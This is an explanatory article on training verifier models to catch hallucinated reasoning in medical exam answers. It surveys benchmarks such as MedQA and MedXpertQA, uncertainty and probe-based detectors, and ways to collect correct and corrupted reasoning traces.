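# Training a verifier to flag hallucinated reasoning in medical question answering

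## Medical exam questions, reasoning traces and verifiers

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer multiple-choice questions from medical licensing and medical school exams. They usually write out their reasoning before choosing an option, and that reasoning can include invented or false medical claims, called hallucinations, stated as confidently as true ones. One way to catch hallucinations is to train a second model on examples of correct and incorrect reasoning until it can tell the two apart on questions it has never seen.

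The generator is the model that answers the question, and the reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that leads to its answer. The verifier is a separate model that must judge the trace without access to the correct answer. Many papers call the verifier a reward model because developers also use its scores as the reward when they train a generator.

Most of this work uses exam questions because they come with an answer key. Researchers can generate thousands of traces and sort them by whether the final answer matches the key, without paying a physician to read them. The keys contain some errors, and exams leave out much of what clinicians do, but few other sources in medicine offer right-or-wrong marks on that scale.

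### The exam benchmarks

In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) built MedQA from medical board exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The English part has 12,723 questions, of which 10,178 are for training. Some ask for a single fact, while others give a long description of a patient's history, examination and laboratory results and ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best treatment. The team randomly deleted one wrong option from each question to comply with fair-use law, leaving four options, so random guessing is right a quarter of the time. Two experts with medical degrees checked 100 questions against the 18 textbooks the team had collected and found enough evidence to answer 88 of them. The textbooks alone would therefore not be enough to judge whether a reasoning trace for any of the other 12 was right.

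*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) is much larger, with 193,155 questions from Indian postgraduate entrance exams and mock tests in 21 subjects. Its questions are also much shorter, averaging about 13 tokens (roughly, words). Each comes with the answer and a written explanation of it. The mock tests form the training set and the real exams form the development and test sets, because exams tend to repeat similar questions and a random split would put them in both the training and evaluation sets. The test set's answers are not public, so *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2024), like other evaluations, uses the development set instead.

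MMLU is a general test of 57 subjects, six of which make up its "medical part". *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) lists 272 test questions in professional medicine, 265 in clinical knowledge, 173 in college medicine, 144 in college biology, 135 in anatomy and 100 in medical genetics. Some questions are only loosely related to medicine, such as a sample college medicine question about what determines success in sport.

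*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) takes research questions from the titles of biomedical articles, and the generator has to answer yes, no or maybe from the article's abstract with the conclusion removed. Two annotators, only one of whom could read the conclusion, set the answer key for 1,000 questions. They discussed their disagreements and dropped any question they still could not agree on. A "yes" in this key therefore means that one study's abstract supports yes, though later trials may have overturned that finding.

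*MedXpertQA* is the hardest of the five. Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) started from 37,543 questions, many of them from American specialty board exams, and kept 4,460. They removed any question that one of their basic screening models answered correctly in all four attempts, had other models rephrase the remaining questions and write extra wrong options, and then had licensed physicians review the result. The text-only questions have ten options each, so a random guess has a one in ten chance of being right.

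| Benchmark | Source of the questions | Answer format | Usual text-only test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (English) | US licensing exams and mock tests | Four options | 1,273 |
| MedMCQA | Indian postgraduate entrance exams | Four options | 4,183 |
| MMLU, medical part | Six subjects of a general test | Four options | 1,089 |
| PubMedQA | Titles and abstracts of research articles | Yes, no or maybe | 500 |
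| MedXpertQA | US licensing and specialty board exams | Ten options | 2,450 |

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tests 61 models on a suite that includes several of these sets. The mean score was 0.78 on MedQA, 0.66 on MedMCQA and 0.24 on MedXpertQA. Those means include some very small models, and the best models score far higher. Zuo and colleagues cite 96% on MedQA for a model from 2024. A generator that is nearly always right on MedQA leaves few mistakes there for a verifier to learn from. MedXpertQA may not stay hard for long either. *ClinHallu* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports 85% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash on image questions from MedXpertQA, though its selection was probably easier than the full set because it kept only questions for which another model had produced a trace that supported the keyed answer.

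### What makes a trace hallucinated

Here is an invented question in the style of MedQA. A woman who is nine weeks pregnant has pain when urinating. A urine culture grows *Escherichia coli* that is sensitive to all four drugs below. She has no fever, back pain or allergies. Which drug is the best choice: (A) ciprofloxacin, (B) doxycycline, (C) cefalexin or (D) trimethoprim? The correct answer is C, and a sound reasoning trace might run as follows.

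1. The symptoms and the culture point to a bladder infection, which needs treatment in pregnancy.
2. Doctors usually avoid ciprofloxacin and doxycycline in pregnancy because of possible harm to fetal cartilage, bone and teeth.
3. Trimethoprim interferes with folate, which the fetus needs early on, so it is a poor choice in the first trimester.
4. Cefalexin is acceptable in pregnancy and works against this organism. The answer is C.

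A trace is hallucinated if at least one step is medically false, is unsupported by the case, or does not follow from what came before, whether or not the final answer is correct. Suppose step 3 rejected trimethoprim because it damages the fetus's hearing. That claim is false, but the trace would still end at C and match the answer key. Or suppose step 1 mentioned the patient's fever and flank pain. The step would be medically sound, since those signs suggest a kidney infection, but the generator would have made them up, and the case rules them out.

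A trace can also fail through faulty inference. Suppose steps 1 and 2 stay the same, and step 3 correctly states that trimethoprim interferes with folate and that folate matters most in early pregnancy, but then concludes that trimethoprim is the best choice. The facts are all true, but the conclusion contradicts them, and the answer is D. Someone who knew only that D is wrong would have no reason to think that most of the trace was correct.

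Published schemes classify errors in roughly the same way. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, count any misleading medical content as a hallucination and group the types into five clusters, including factual errors, fabricated sources and incomplete chains of reasoning. Their examples include an invented drug called "Penmerol", amoxicillin for a patient whose notes record a severe penicillin allergy, and the claim that lung infections are the main cause of congestive heart failure. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) has a usefully strict rule for single steps, which counts a step as a factual error if even one claim in it is incorrect or lacks support in established knowledge. The rule applies to each step separately, so a step that repeats an earlier false claim is also an error, but a step is not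 an error merely because an earlier one was.

False facts seem to be the commoner trouble. *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025) examined answers from a small Llama model with three questions: whether the answer used the information in the case, whether it contained mistakes of medical knowledge, and whether it contained mistakes of logic. Limited medical knowledge was the main bottleneck. Yang and colleagues got a similar result with numbers attached. They had models answer questions about medical images in separate stages for seeing, recalling knowledge and drawing the conclusion, and they supplied correct material for the earlier stages before they judged a later one, so that one mistake would not count twice. Averaged over four datasets, Gemini 3 Flash hallucinated in 4.0% of knowledge stages and 2.3% of reasoning stages; for the much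 weaker Qwen2.5-VL-7B the figures were 45.5% and 18.1%. All eleven models had more trouble with knowledge than with reasoning. (A language model did the judging, against reference traces that another model had written, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.)

*From Small to Large* (2026) compares two Qwen models' explanations for one MedMCQA question. Both explanations are fluent, confident and of the same length, but they differ on a single anatomical fact, which decides the answer. According to the same study, incorrect answers from the models it tested typically carry a wrong premise confidently through to the end. A verifier that only checked whether the steps were consistent with each other would accept such a trace, so it also needs some medical knowledge.

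### What a verifier receives and returns

A verifier takes the question, the options and the trace as input. It usually outputs a number between 0 and 1, which developers read as the probability that the trace, or a step in it, is correct. They then pick a threshold, say 0.5, and flag any trace or step that scores below it.

An outcome reward model gives one score to the whole trace. It is called an outcome model because it is usually trained on whether the final answer is right, though it can read every step. A process reward model scores each step, taking into account the question and the steps before it. Judging the whole trace then requires combining the step scores, and the result depends on the rule used. If four steps score 0.95, 0.90, 0.20 and 0.90, the average is still fairly high at 0.74, but the minimum of 0.20 and the product of 0.15 both reveal the bad step. The textbook *Foundations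 of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) gives the minimum and the average as options. It also describes verifiers that write a critique in words, from which a developer can still get a numerical score by using the probability that the model assigns to the word "Correct".

In medical AI, "verifier" can also mean a tool that checks only the final answer. In *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) turned 40,000 questions from MedQA and MedMCQA into open-ended questions and used them to train a medical reasoning model. Their "medical verifier" is OpenAI's GPT-4o, prompted to compare the model's final answer with the known correct answer and return True or False. This suits the task because diseases and drugs go by several names, which simple text matching can miss. On a hand-checked sample of 200 cases, GPT-4o judged 96.5% of answers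 correctly in the first stage of training and 94.5% in the second, compared with 70.5% and 74.5% for text matching.

The checker does not judge the reasoning steps. When Chen and colleagues built their training data, the generator kept revising its reasoning until the checker returned True, so a trace with a false claim in the middle could pass as easily as one without errors. The checker also cannot be used on new questions whose answers are unknown, because it needs the correct answer as an input. It can help label traces for training a verifier, but it cannot replace one.

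Trained verifiers in the stricter sense come from mathematics. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 school problems, labelled every solution by its final answer alone, and trained a model to predict the label from the problem and the solution. For each new problem, they again sampled 100 solutions and kept the one with the highest score, a procedure now known as best-of-N. The gain was about what they would have expected from a generator thirty times larger. They acknowledged that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning and so get the wrong label. To address this, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, paid people to label 800,000 individual steps across 75,000 solutions. Their process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2%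 of a set of competition problems and clearly beat an outcome reward model trained on about ten times as many solutions.

Best-of-N differs from flagging because it compares only traces for the same question. A verifier could rank those traces well but give generally higher scores on some questions than on others, in which case no single threshold would separate good traces from bad.

### Measuring detection

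Suppose a verifier reads 1,000 traces, of which 200 are hallucinated. The counts are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated traces | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Correct traces | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Error recall is the share of hallucinated traces that the verifier flags, here 140 of 200, or 70%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct traces that it wrongly flags, here 80 of 800, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged traces that are in fact hallucinated, here 140 of 220, or 64%. Plain accuracy would be 86%, which is less impressive than it sounds because a verifier that never flagged anything would score 80%.

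F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and error recall, which is twice their product divided by their sum. For this table it is 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a verifier cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. Precision and F1 both depend on the base rate, the share of traces that are wrong, which is 20% here and may be very different elsewhere.

All of these figures also change with the threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a threshold because it uses the scores themselves. It is the probability that the verifier scores a randomly chosen hallucinated trace as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the verifier in the table could output only "flag" or "no flag", its AUROC would be 0.80.

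The same arithmetic works for steps instead of traces, and in either case the result depends on who judged which ones were correct. If the 200 came from an answer key and not from physicians who read the steps, the trace that rejected trimethoprim over hearing damage is counted as "correct", and flagging it counts as a false alarm.

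## Why the answering model's own uncertainty misses some errors

The easiest way to look for errors is to measure the generator's own uncertainty, which doesn't require a verifier. An uncertain generator tends to spread its probability over several answers, so a developer can flag the answers where that spread is widest. This catches many mistakes, but it misses confidently wrong answers, which are incorrect answers that the generator gives with low measured uncertainty. Catching those is a major reason to train a separate model.

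### Ways to measure uncertainty

A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The simplest uncertainty score, the mean negative log-likelihood, is the average of the natural logarithms of the chosen tokens' probabilities, with the sign flipped. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 scores (0.11 + 0.22 + 0.69) / 3 = 0.34, and complete certainty would score 0. Without the averaging, long answers would look more uncertain than short ones just because they have more tokens.

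This score confuses uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. "Cefalexin" and "the best choice is cefalexin" are the same answer, but the generator has to divide its probability between them. To get around this, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured how much the meaning varies:

1. Ask the generator the same question about ten times, with random sampling switched on so that the answers can differ.
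2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model checks.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group.

A fuller version weights each answer by its probability, but simple counts worked about as well. On a multiple-choice question, the second step can just mean sorting the answers by option letter. Here are three invented outcomes for the earlier question about a bladder infection in pregnancy, whose correct answer is cefalexin.

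| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 6 cefalexin, 3 trimethoprim, 1 doxycycline | 0.90 |
| 10 cefalexin | 0 |
| 10 trimethoprim | 0 |

The last two rows get the same score, though one answer is right and the other is wrong every time.

Semantic entropy is still a good detector on average. Over 30 combinations of models and question sets, Farquhar and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.79 for spotting wrong answers, against 0.69 for ordinary entropy, which ignores meaning. Its main drawback is that the model has to generate ten extra answers per question. A semantic entropy probe avoids most of that computation. While a generator processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations or hidden states. A probe is a small classifier, often just a logistic regression, that takes these numbers as input. Researchers compute semantic entropy from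 the extra answers for some training questions, then train the probe to predict from the activations whether it will be high or low. The trained probe can then make its prediction after one pass through the question. But because it is trained to predict semantic entropy, even a perfect probe would miss the errors that semantic entropy misses.

A developer can also ask the model how sure it is. In *Rethinking LLM Verification*, Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judge each option of 1,000 medical questions as true, false or unknown, and give probabilities. Without reference material, it chose "unknown" for only about 2% of the options, and about 10% of its other verdicts were wrong. Its stated confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.69, which is useful, but many errors still received high confidence.

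The methods rank similarly on medical exam questions. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) compared several on 1,810 questions from eleven specialties, using ten open models, and semantic entropy performed best overall. On two reasoning models, they also tested a method that needs much less computation, a regression on the number of tokens, self-directed questions and occurrences of "Wait" in the trace. It performed nearly as well as semantic entropy. A verifier could pick up the same signs of hesitation from the text, and would then presumably miss the confidently wrong traces too.

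### Confidently wrong answers

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, such as naming one protein as a drug's target on one attempt and a different protein on the next. They acknowledged that it does not help when a generator has learned a false claim from its training data and repeats it every time.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested detectors separately on self-consistent errors and other errors from four generators. They took wrong answers to trivia and science questions, sampled 15 more answers to each question, and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original. Semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on the others. Scores below 0.5 are possible because the self-consistent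 errors were selected for varying little, while some correct answers do vary.

As models in the Qwen and Llama families grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but self-consistent errors, which repeat across samples, stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. The errors that remain in a strong generator are therefore more likely to be the kind that repeated sampling can't reveal. Testoni and Calixto's results in medicine are compatible with this. Their smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, answered only about 51% of obstetrics and gynaecology questions correctly but had the best AUROC on them, while some larger models were right more often but overconfident on their few mistakes.

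A model's own uncertainty can miss errors that come from popular misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, and found an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes trained to recognise correct answers. Wrong answers varied slightly more than right ones, but not enough to be of much use. Training can also lower entropy. According to *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), models trained to follow instructions may give answers with little variation in meaning even when they are uncertain.

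A second model can help because different generators tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore fed each generator's answers to another model and trained a probe on that model's activations. Combining this probe with one trained on the generator's own activations improved detection of self-consistent errors for every generator and both question sets. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to science questions, the Llama 3.1 70B probe alone scored higher (0.87) than the probe on Qwen itself (0.83).

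### Adding a correctness probe

A correctness probe also takes activations as input, but its training labels record whether the generator's answer was right. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a probe could catch errors that entropy misses. They used questions from TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (the open-ended questions that Chen and colleagues made from MedQA and MedMCQA). The four generators were small, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters.

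The team drew 1,000 questions for each set. Each generator answered every question once at low randomness, and another language model marked that answer right or wrong. The generator also gave ten answers at higher randomness, which the team used to compute semantic entropy. They trained the probe on 70% of the questions, used 15% to choose thresholds, and tested on the remaining 15%, about 150 questions. To combine the two signals, they fitted a second logistic regression whose only inputs were the entropy score and the probe's score.

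The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

| Generator | TriviaQA: entropy | Probe | Both | MedicalQA: entropy | Probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

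Which signal works better depends on the generator. On TriviaQA, the probe worked better for Qwen, and entropy worked better for Llama and Ministral. Entropy's failure to flag errors is clearest for Qwen. A large group of its answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero, and the probe gave many of the wrong ones a higher risk. The correlation between the two signals on TriviaQA was only moderate, from 0.34 for Gemma to 0.54 for Qwen, so each has some information the other lacks.

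Phillips and colleagues report that combining the signals generally improves detection. This is true for the scores that take little compute. Adding the probe raised the AUROC of mean negative log-likelihood in 10 of the 12 pairings of generator and question set, and that of the semantic entropy probe in 9. The evidence is weaker for semantic entropy computed from ten real samples, where the AUROC rose in 5 pairings, all with Qwen or Gemma, and fell in 7. With so few test questions, many of the differences could be noise, though Ministral's drop on MedicalQA from 0.77 to 0.63 is hard to attribute to noise alone. The team fitted the combination on the same questions as the probe, which likely contributed to the drop by making the probe look more reliable than it is.

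Although the probe is said to predict "correctness", it can't check the answer, because it reads the activations at the end of the question, before the generator has written anything. It can learn which questions this generator tends to get wrong. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) separates recognising hard questions from judging answers by comparing answers both across questions and within one question. Recognising hard questions helps only with the first comparison. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little across questions once the baseline included difficulty, but they still helped to tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. A probe that reads only the question can't do this because it gives all traces for that question the same score, which also makes it useless for choosing between them in best-of-N.

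Probes that also use the answer have had mixed results on medical questions. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, trained linear probes on MedQA and got AUROCs of 0.51, 0.70 and 0.74 for Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Adding a few trainable inputs to the frozen model raised the AUROC for the largest model to 0.84. But when they trained probes for Gemma 3 12B on trivia and school mathematics and tested them on MedQA, the results were close to chance with or without the added inputs. A correctness probe for medicine therefore seems to need medical training examples.

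All of this concerns short answers. Phillips and colleagues say it is unclear whether the same failure occurs, or whether combining signals still helps, with long answers and multi-step reasoning. Neither semantic entropy over final answers nor a probe trained on final answers would be expected to flag a false step in a reasoning trace that ends at the right answer.

### Answering only when the risk is low

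A risk score can be used for selective prediction, where the system answers a question only if the score is below a threshold, and otherwise declines or passes the question to a person. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Lowering the threshold reduces coverage and, if the score is informative, also reduces selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold.

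Confidently wrong answers limit how far a system can reduce its risk by answering fewer questions. Suppose a generator answers 100 questions and gets 30 wrong. Forty of its answers have zero semantic entropy, and 6 of those are wrong. With the threshold at zero, the system gives only those 40 answers, so coverage is 40% and the risk is 15%. A hospital that wanted a risk of at most 5% could not reach it with a stricter threshold, because the 40 answers have the same score and the system must give all of them or none. A second signal that ranks those answers could allow a lower risk.

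Phillips and colleagues found this pattern with Ministral on BioASQ. Methods based on entropy alone could bring the error rate below 15% only by answering very few questions, and adding the probe lowered this limit. In this case, adding the probe to semantic entropy improved the risk-coverage curve but reduced the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.79. This can happen because AUROC counts every pair of right and wrong answers equally, while a strict safety target depends mostly on the answers that look safest. Adding the probe to semantic entropy improved the curve in 7 of the 12 pairings, so it helps some generators but not others.

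The team also chose thresholds on one set of questions to meet target error rates of 5% to 30%, and measured how far the actual error rates on new questions were from the targets. MedicalQA was the clearest exception to the benefit of combining the probe with semantic entropy. The generators answered only 17% to 23% of its questions correctly, and neither the probe alone nor the combination reliably improved on semantic entropy. Even semantic entropy, the best single method there, missed its targets by 41 percentage points on average. For Gemma, six of the seven methods had the same large gap, which is what the formula gives when a system declines every question. Phillips and colleagues' explanation is that a probe is harder to calibrate when the generator is seldom right. The best current generators are right far more often, so these figures may not apply to them, but a threshold chosen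 on trivia may still miss its target error rate on medical questions.

### Invented names in long answers

A long medical answer can contain dozens of claims, and one uncertainty score for the whole answer doesn't show which of them is false. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score every token as the generator writes it. The probes target entities, such as names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet used web search to label each entity in thousands of long answers as supported or not, and the probes learned to predict those labels from the generator's activations. A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, small add-on weights that slightly change the generator.

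Obeso and colleagues tested the probes on HealthBench, a set of health conversations held out of training. For Llama 3.3 70B, the LoRA probe had an AUROC of 0.91, the plain linear probe 0.87, and a version of semantic entropy adapted to long answers 0.60. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the LoRA probe caught 71% of errors, compared with 26% for semantic entropy. They consider that too low for use in practice. In a separate test on factual questions, the system declined to answer whenever the score was high, and it lost about half of its correct answers before hallucinations fell meaningfully.

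The labels limit what these figures can show. When the team planted known errors in text from Wikipedia, the labelling procedure caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. And many medical errors don't involve an invented entity. The probe's training suits it to a made-up drug like "Penmerol". The false claim that trimethoprim damages the fetus's hearing links a real drug to a real harm, and Obeso and colleagues name such relational errors as a limitation, along with errors of reasoning. (The probes did do well on mathematics problems, with AUROCs of about 0.88, so they may have learned something broader than their labels.)

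### Disagreement among several models

CHECK, from Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, has one part that compares answers with a database of clinical trials and another that needs no database. The second part runs an existing answer through five open models and records the probabilities that each model assigns to the answer's tokens. From these it computes how uncertain each model is and how much the models disagree. A classifier trained on labelled examples then converts these measures into a probability of hallucination.

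Disagreement among the five models might catch confidently wrong answers, because a false claim that gets a high probability from one model may get a low probability from the others. This won't work if all five have learned the same falsehood, and three of them are Llama models, so their mistakes may well overlap. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues leave such shared errors to the database or to human experts.

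The MedQA test used the answer options, 1,273 true and 3,819 false, and contained no reasoning traces. The classifier had an accuracy of 90% and an AUROC of 0.95. Always answering "false" would score 75%, because three of the four options for each question are wrong. The classifier flagged 94% of the false options but also 21% of the true ones. Examiners wrote the options, and many of the false ones are probably easier to reject than the mistakes a good generator makes.

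GPT-4o was more likely to be wrong on the MedQA questions that CHECK rated riskier, though most of its answers to them were still right. It was right more than 96% of the time on the 30% of questions rated safest, and between 70% and 87% of the time across the riskiest 40%. Sampling 12 answers to each of those riskier questions and taking the majority answer raised overall accuracy from 90.9% to 92.1%.

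On disease descriptions that GPT-4o had deliberately falsified, CHECK's AUROC was 0.96 for whole paragraphs but 0.76 for single claims. Checking a reasoning trace step by step may therefore be less reliable than checking longer passages, since a step is often just one or two claims.

### What each detector needs from the generator

Developers can use activations only if they can run the model themselves or its owner exposes them, and many commercial models keep them hidden.

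| Detector | What it reads | Needs the generator's internals or probabilities? | Needs labels of right and wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean negative log-likelihood | Token probabilities of the answer | Yes | No |
| Semantic entropy, simple version | Text of about ten answers | No, but must query it repeatedly | No |
| Semantic entropy probe | Activations on the question | Yes | No |
| Correctness probe of Phillips and colleagues | Activations on the question | Yes | Yes |
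| Token probes of Obeso and colleagues | Activations on the answer | Usually, though another model can read the text instead | Yes |
| CHECK's classifier | Answer text, through five other models' token probabilities | No | Yes |

Token probes lose little accuracy when they check text from another model. When Obeso and colleagues used a probe on one model to check text from another, the AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on the probe's own model. Mrykhin and Malykh found that the best detector for a generator's trivia answers was usually the one built on the largest model, even if that model hadn't written the answers. Detection seems to depend more on having a capable model read the text than on privileged access to the generator.

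How the developer gets a verdict from that model also matters. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tested four models on whether an answer was supported by documents supplied with it. A linear probe on their activations had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.89, while asking the same models whether any part of the answer was unsupported gave 0.42 to 0.73. The probe's scores became unreliable for generators with a much lower error rate than the training data, though recalibration may reduce this problem. The task was also easier in one respect than judging a medical exam answer, because the evidence was in the documents.

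## Collecting correct and incorrect reasoning traces

To train a verifier, researchers need thousands of reasoning traces, some correct and some hallucinated. They can have a generator answer exam questions many times and keep the mistakes it makes, use a search that branches the reasoning at every step, or insert errors into correct traces. The choice determines which mistakes the verifier is trained on, and so probably which ones it will detect later.

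### Sampling whole traces

Sampling traces requires only a model to generate them and questions with known answers. For *Med-PRM*, Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) took all 10,178 MedQA training questions, added 500 each from MedMCQA, PubMedQA and MMLU, and sampled 16 traces per question, giving almost 187,000 before filtering. They dropped traces with fewer than three steps or more than nine, to avoid shallow or degenerate reasoning, and capped the number of correct traces per question. A large language model then labelled the steps, and the whole dataset cost less than $20.

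Sampled traces contain mistakes that a generator really makes, which is the main appeal of sampling. But researchers can't choose the kind of mistake, and they can't tell from a wrong final answer which step was wrong.

Better generators also produce fewer incorrect traces to collect. If a generator has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, about five of its 16 traces will end in a wrong answer on average. At 95%, the average is less than one, and there is a 44% chance that all 16 answers are right. At 99%, that chance is 85%. In practice, a good generator is nearly always right on most questions and often wrong on a few hard ones, so most incorrect traces come from those few.

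Sampling from several generators can add variety. In *ReasonMed*, Sun, Qian and colleagues (2025) collected 1.75 million traces from complementary models and reduced them to 370,000 good ones, partly by having a model repair the steps that a verifier had marked as error-prone. They wanted examples for training generators, but someone training a verifier could use the same procedure and would also want to keep the faulty versions.

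### Growing traces by tree search

Sampled traces for the same question are independent, whereas traces from a tree search share their first steps and then branch. In *MedS3*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) started with 8,000 questions from 16 medical datasets, which cover diagnosis and long documents as well as exam questions. Their generator, a small model called Llama 3.1 8B, first attempted the questions several times, and they removed those it always answered correctly. They favoured the questions with the lowest accuracy but limited the ones it never solved to a third of the total.

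Each node in the tree is a reasoning step, and the path from the root to that node is a partial trace. Every node has a value between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the generator is to reach the correct answer from there. The search repeats four operations:

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the search moves to the child with the highest score, v + 2√(ln N / n), where v is the child's value, n is the number of visits to it and N is the number of visits to its parent. The first term favours promising steps, and the second favours steps that the search has rarely tried.
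2. **Expansion.** The generator writes several alternative next steps. If the current value is at least 0.9, it goes straight on to a final answer instead. After a wrong answer, it gets one chance to reflect and continue.
3. **Rollout.** From the chosen node, the generator gives a final answer several times without writing any more steps. It does this 15 times at depth one, five times at depth three, and never fewer than three times. The share of correct answers becomes the node's value.
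4. **Back-propagation.** The search updates every node on the path back to the root. The new value is halfway between the old value and the average value of the node's children, weighted by their visits.

The earlier question about a bladder infection in pregnancy can illustrate the search with invented numbers. A first step that notes the pregnancy has a value of 0.8 after four visits, and an alternative that considers only which drugs work against the organism has a value of 0.4 after one visit. With five visits to the root, their selection scores are 2.07 and 2.94, so the search next tries the second step, which has the higher score. If that step later has two children, one with a value of 1.0 after two visits and one with a value of 0.4 after one visit, their average, weighted by visits, is 0.8, and back-propagation raises the parent's value from 0.4 to 0.6.

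The search stops once it finds more than three correct endings. If it finds none after a set number of tries, the generator must give a final answer from every open branch. Jiang and colleagues discarded trees whose endings were all correct or all wrong. In the remaining trees, each path from the root to a final answer became one training trace, with a value attached to every step.

Two traces in a tree can be identical up to one step and then end differently, which gives some indication of where the reasoning went wrong. But the values measure only whether this generator reaches the keyed answer. A step that rejected trimethoprim because it damages the fetus's hearing would probably keep a high value, because it still leads to cefalexin. Jiang and colleagues adjust their step labels to penalise some cases where a wrong step leads to a right answer. Tree search also requires between three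 and 15 extra answers per rollout, and ten traces with the same opening steps vary less than ten independent ones.

### Planting errors in correct traces

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, started from correct traces and had language models corrupt them. Their questions come from seven datasets, including the five exam benchmarks described earlier. They kept only questions that a fairly weak model, GPT-4o-mini, got wrong in at least four of eight attempts. One dataset, MedCaseReasoning, already had reasoning written by experts. For the other six, three stronger models took turns, for up to five attempts, until one produced a trace that ended in the correct answer.

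The team then turned each generated trace into a graph of evidence and conclusions. Three models extracted the trace's claims as triplets, such as "biopsy – reveals – invasive ductal carcinoma", and a triplet was kept if at least two of the models produced something close to it. In one example about a dislocated shoulder, the models extracted 36 triplets and 10 were kept. A program then found the node closest to the correct answer, kept whatever connected to it, and removed redundant links, such as a direct link from A to C when A leads to B and B leads to C. The team did not build graphs for the expert-written traces. For both kinds of trace, it added notes on which steps matter for safety and which ones later steps depend on.

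These notes help decide where an error should go. For each question, a model judges which of 14 error types could apply, and the system picks one to three of them, favouring types still scarce in the dataset. Another model receives the error's definition, two worked examples and a suggested location, and rewrites the trace to include the error. The table lists ten of the types and how many of the 13,370 corrupted traces contain each.

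| Error type | Change to the trace | Example | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| False medical fact | Replace a fact | Relies on obsolete diagnostic criteria | 8,282 |
| Invented finding | Add information that is not in the case | Calls creatinine normal when the case gives no creatinine result | 5,287 |
| Narrowed diagnosis | Leave out plausible alternatives | Considers only a heart attack in a patient with sudden chest pain | 3,760 |
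| Redundant step | Add something unnecessary | Orders an MRI for clear-cut appendicitis | 3,149 |
| Contradiction | Make two steps conflict | Says there is no fever, then blames dehydration on a high fever | 2,968 |
| Missing safety check | Remove the check | Recommends high-dose anti-inflammatory drugs to a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner | 2,903 |
| Wrong timing | Reverse an order of events or misjudge time | Recommends a clot-dissolving drug too late after a stroke | 2,620 |
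| Wrong context | Ignore the patient's circumstances | Gives a child an adult dose | 2,240 |
| Missing prerequisite | Delete a step that later steps need | Recommends a scan with contrast dye without checking kidney function | 2,105 |
| Wrong number | Alter a value | Converts 3.5 mm to 3.5 cm | 1,759 |

The other four types are circular arguments, overconfident statements that contradict the case, misleading distractors, and the dismissal of other valid options.

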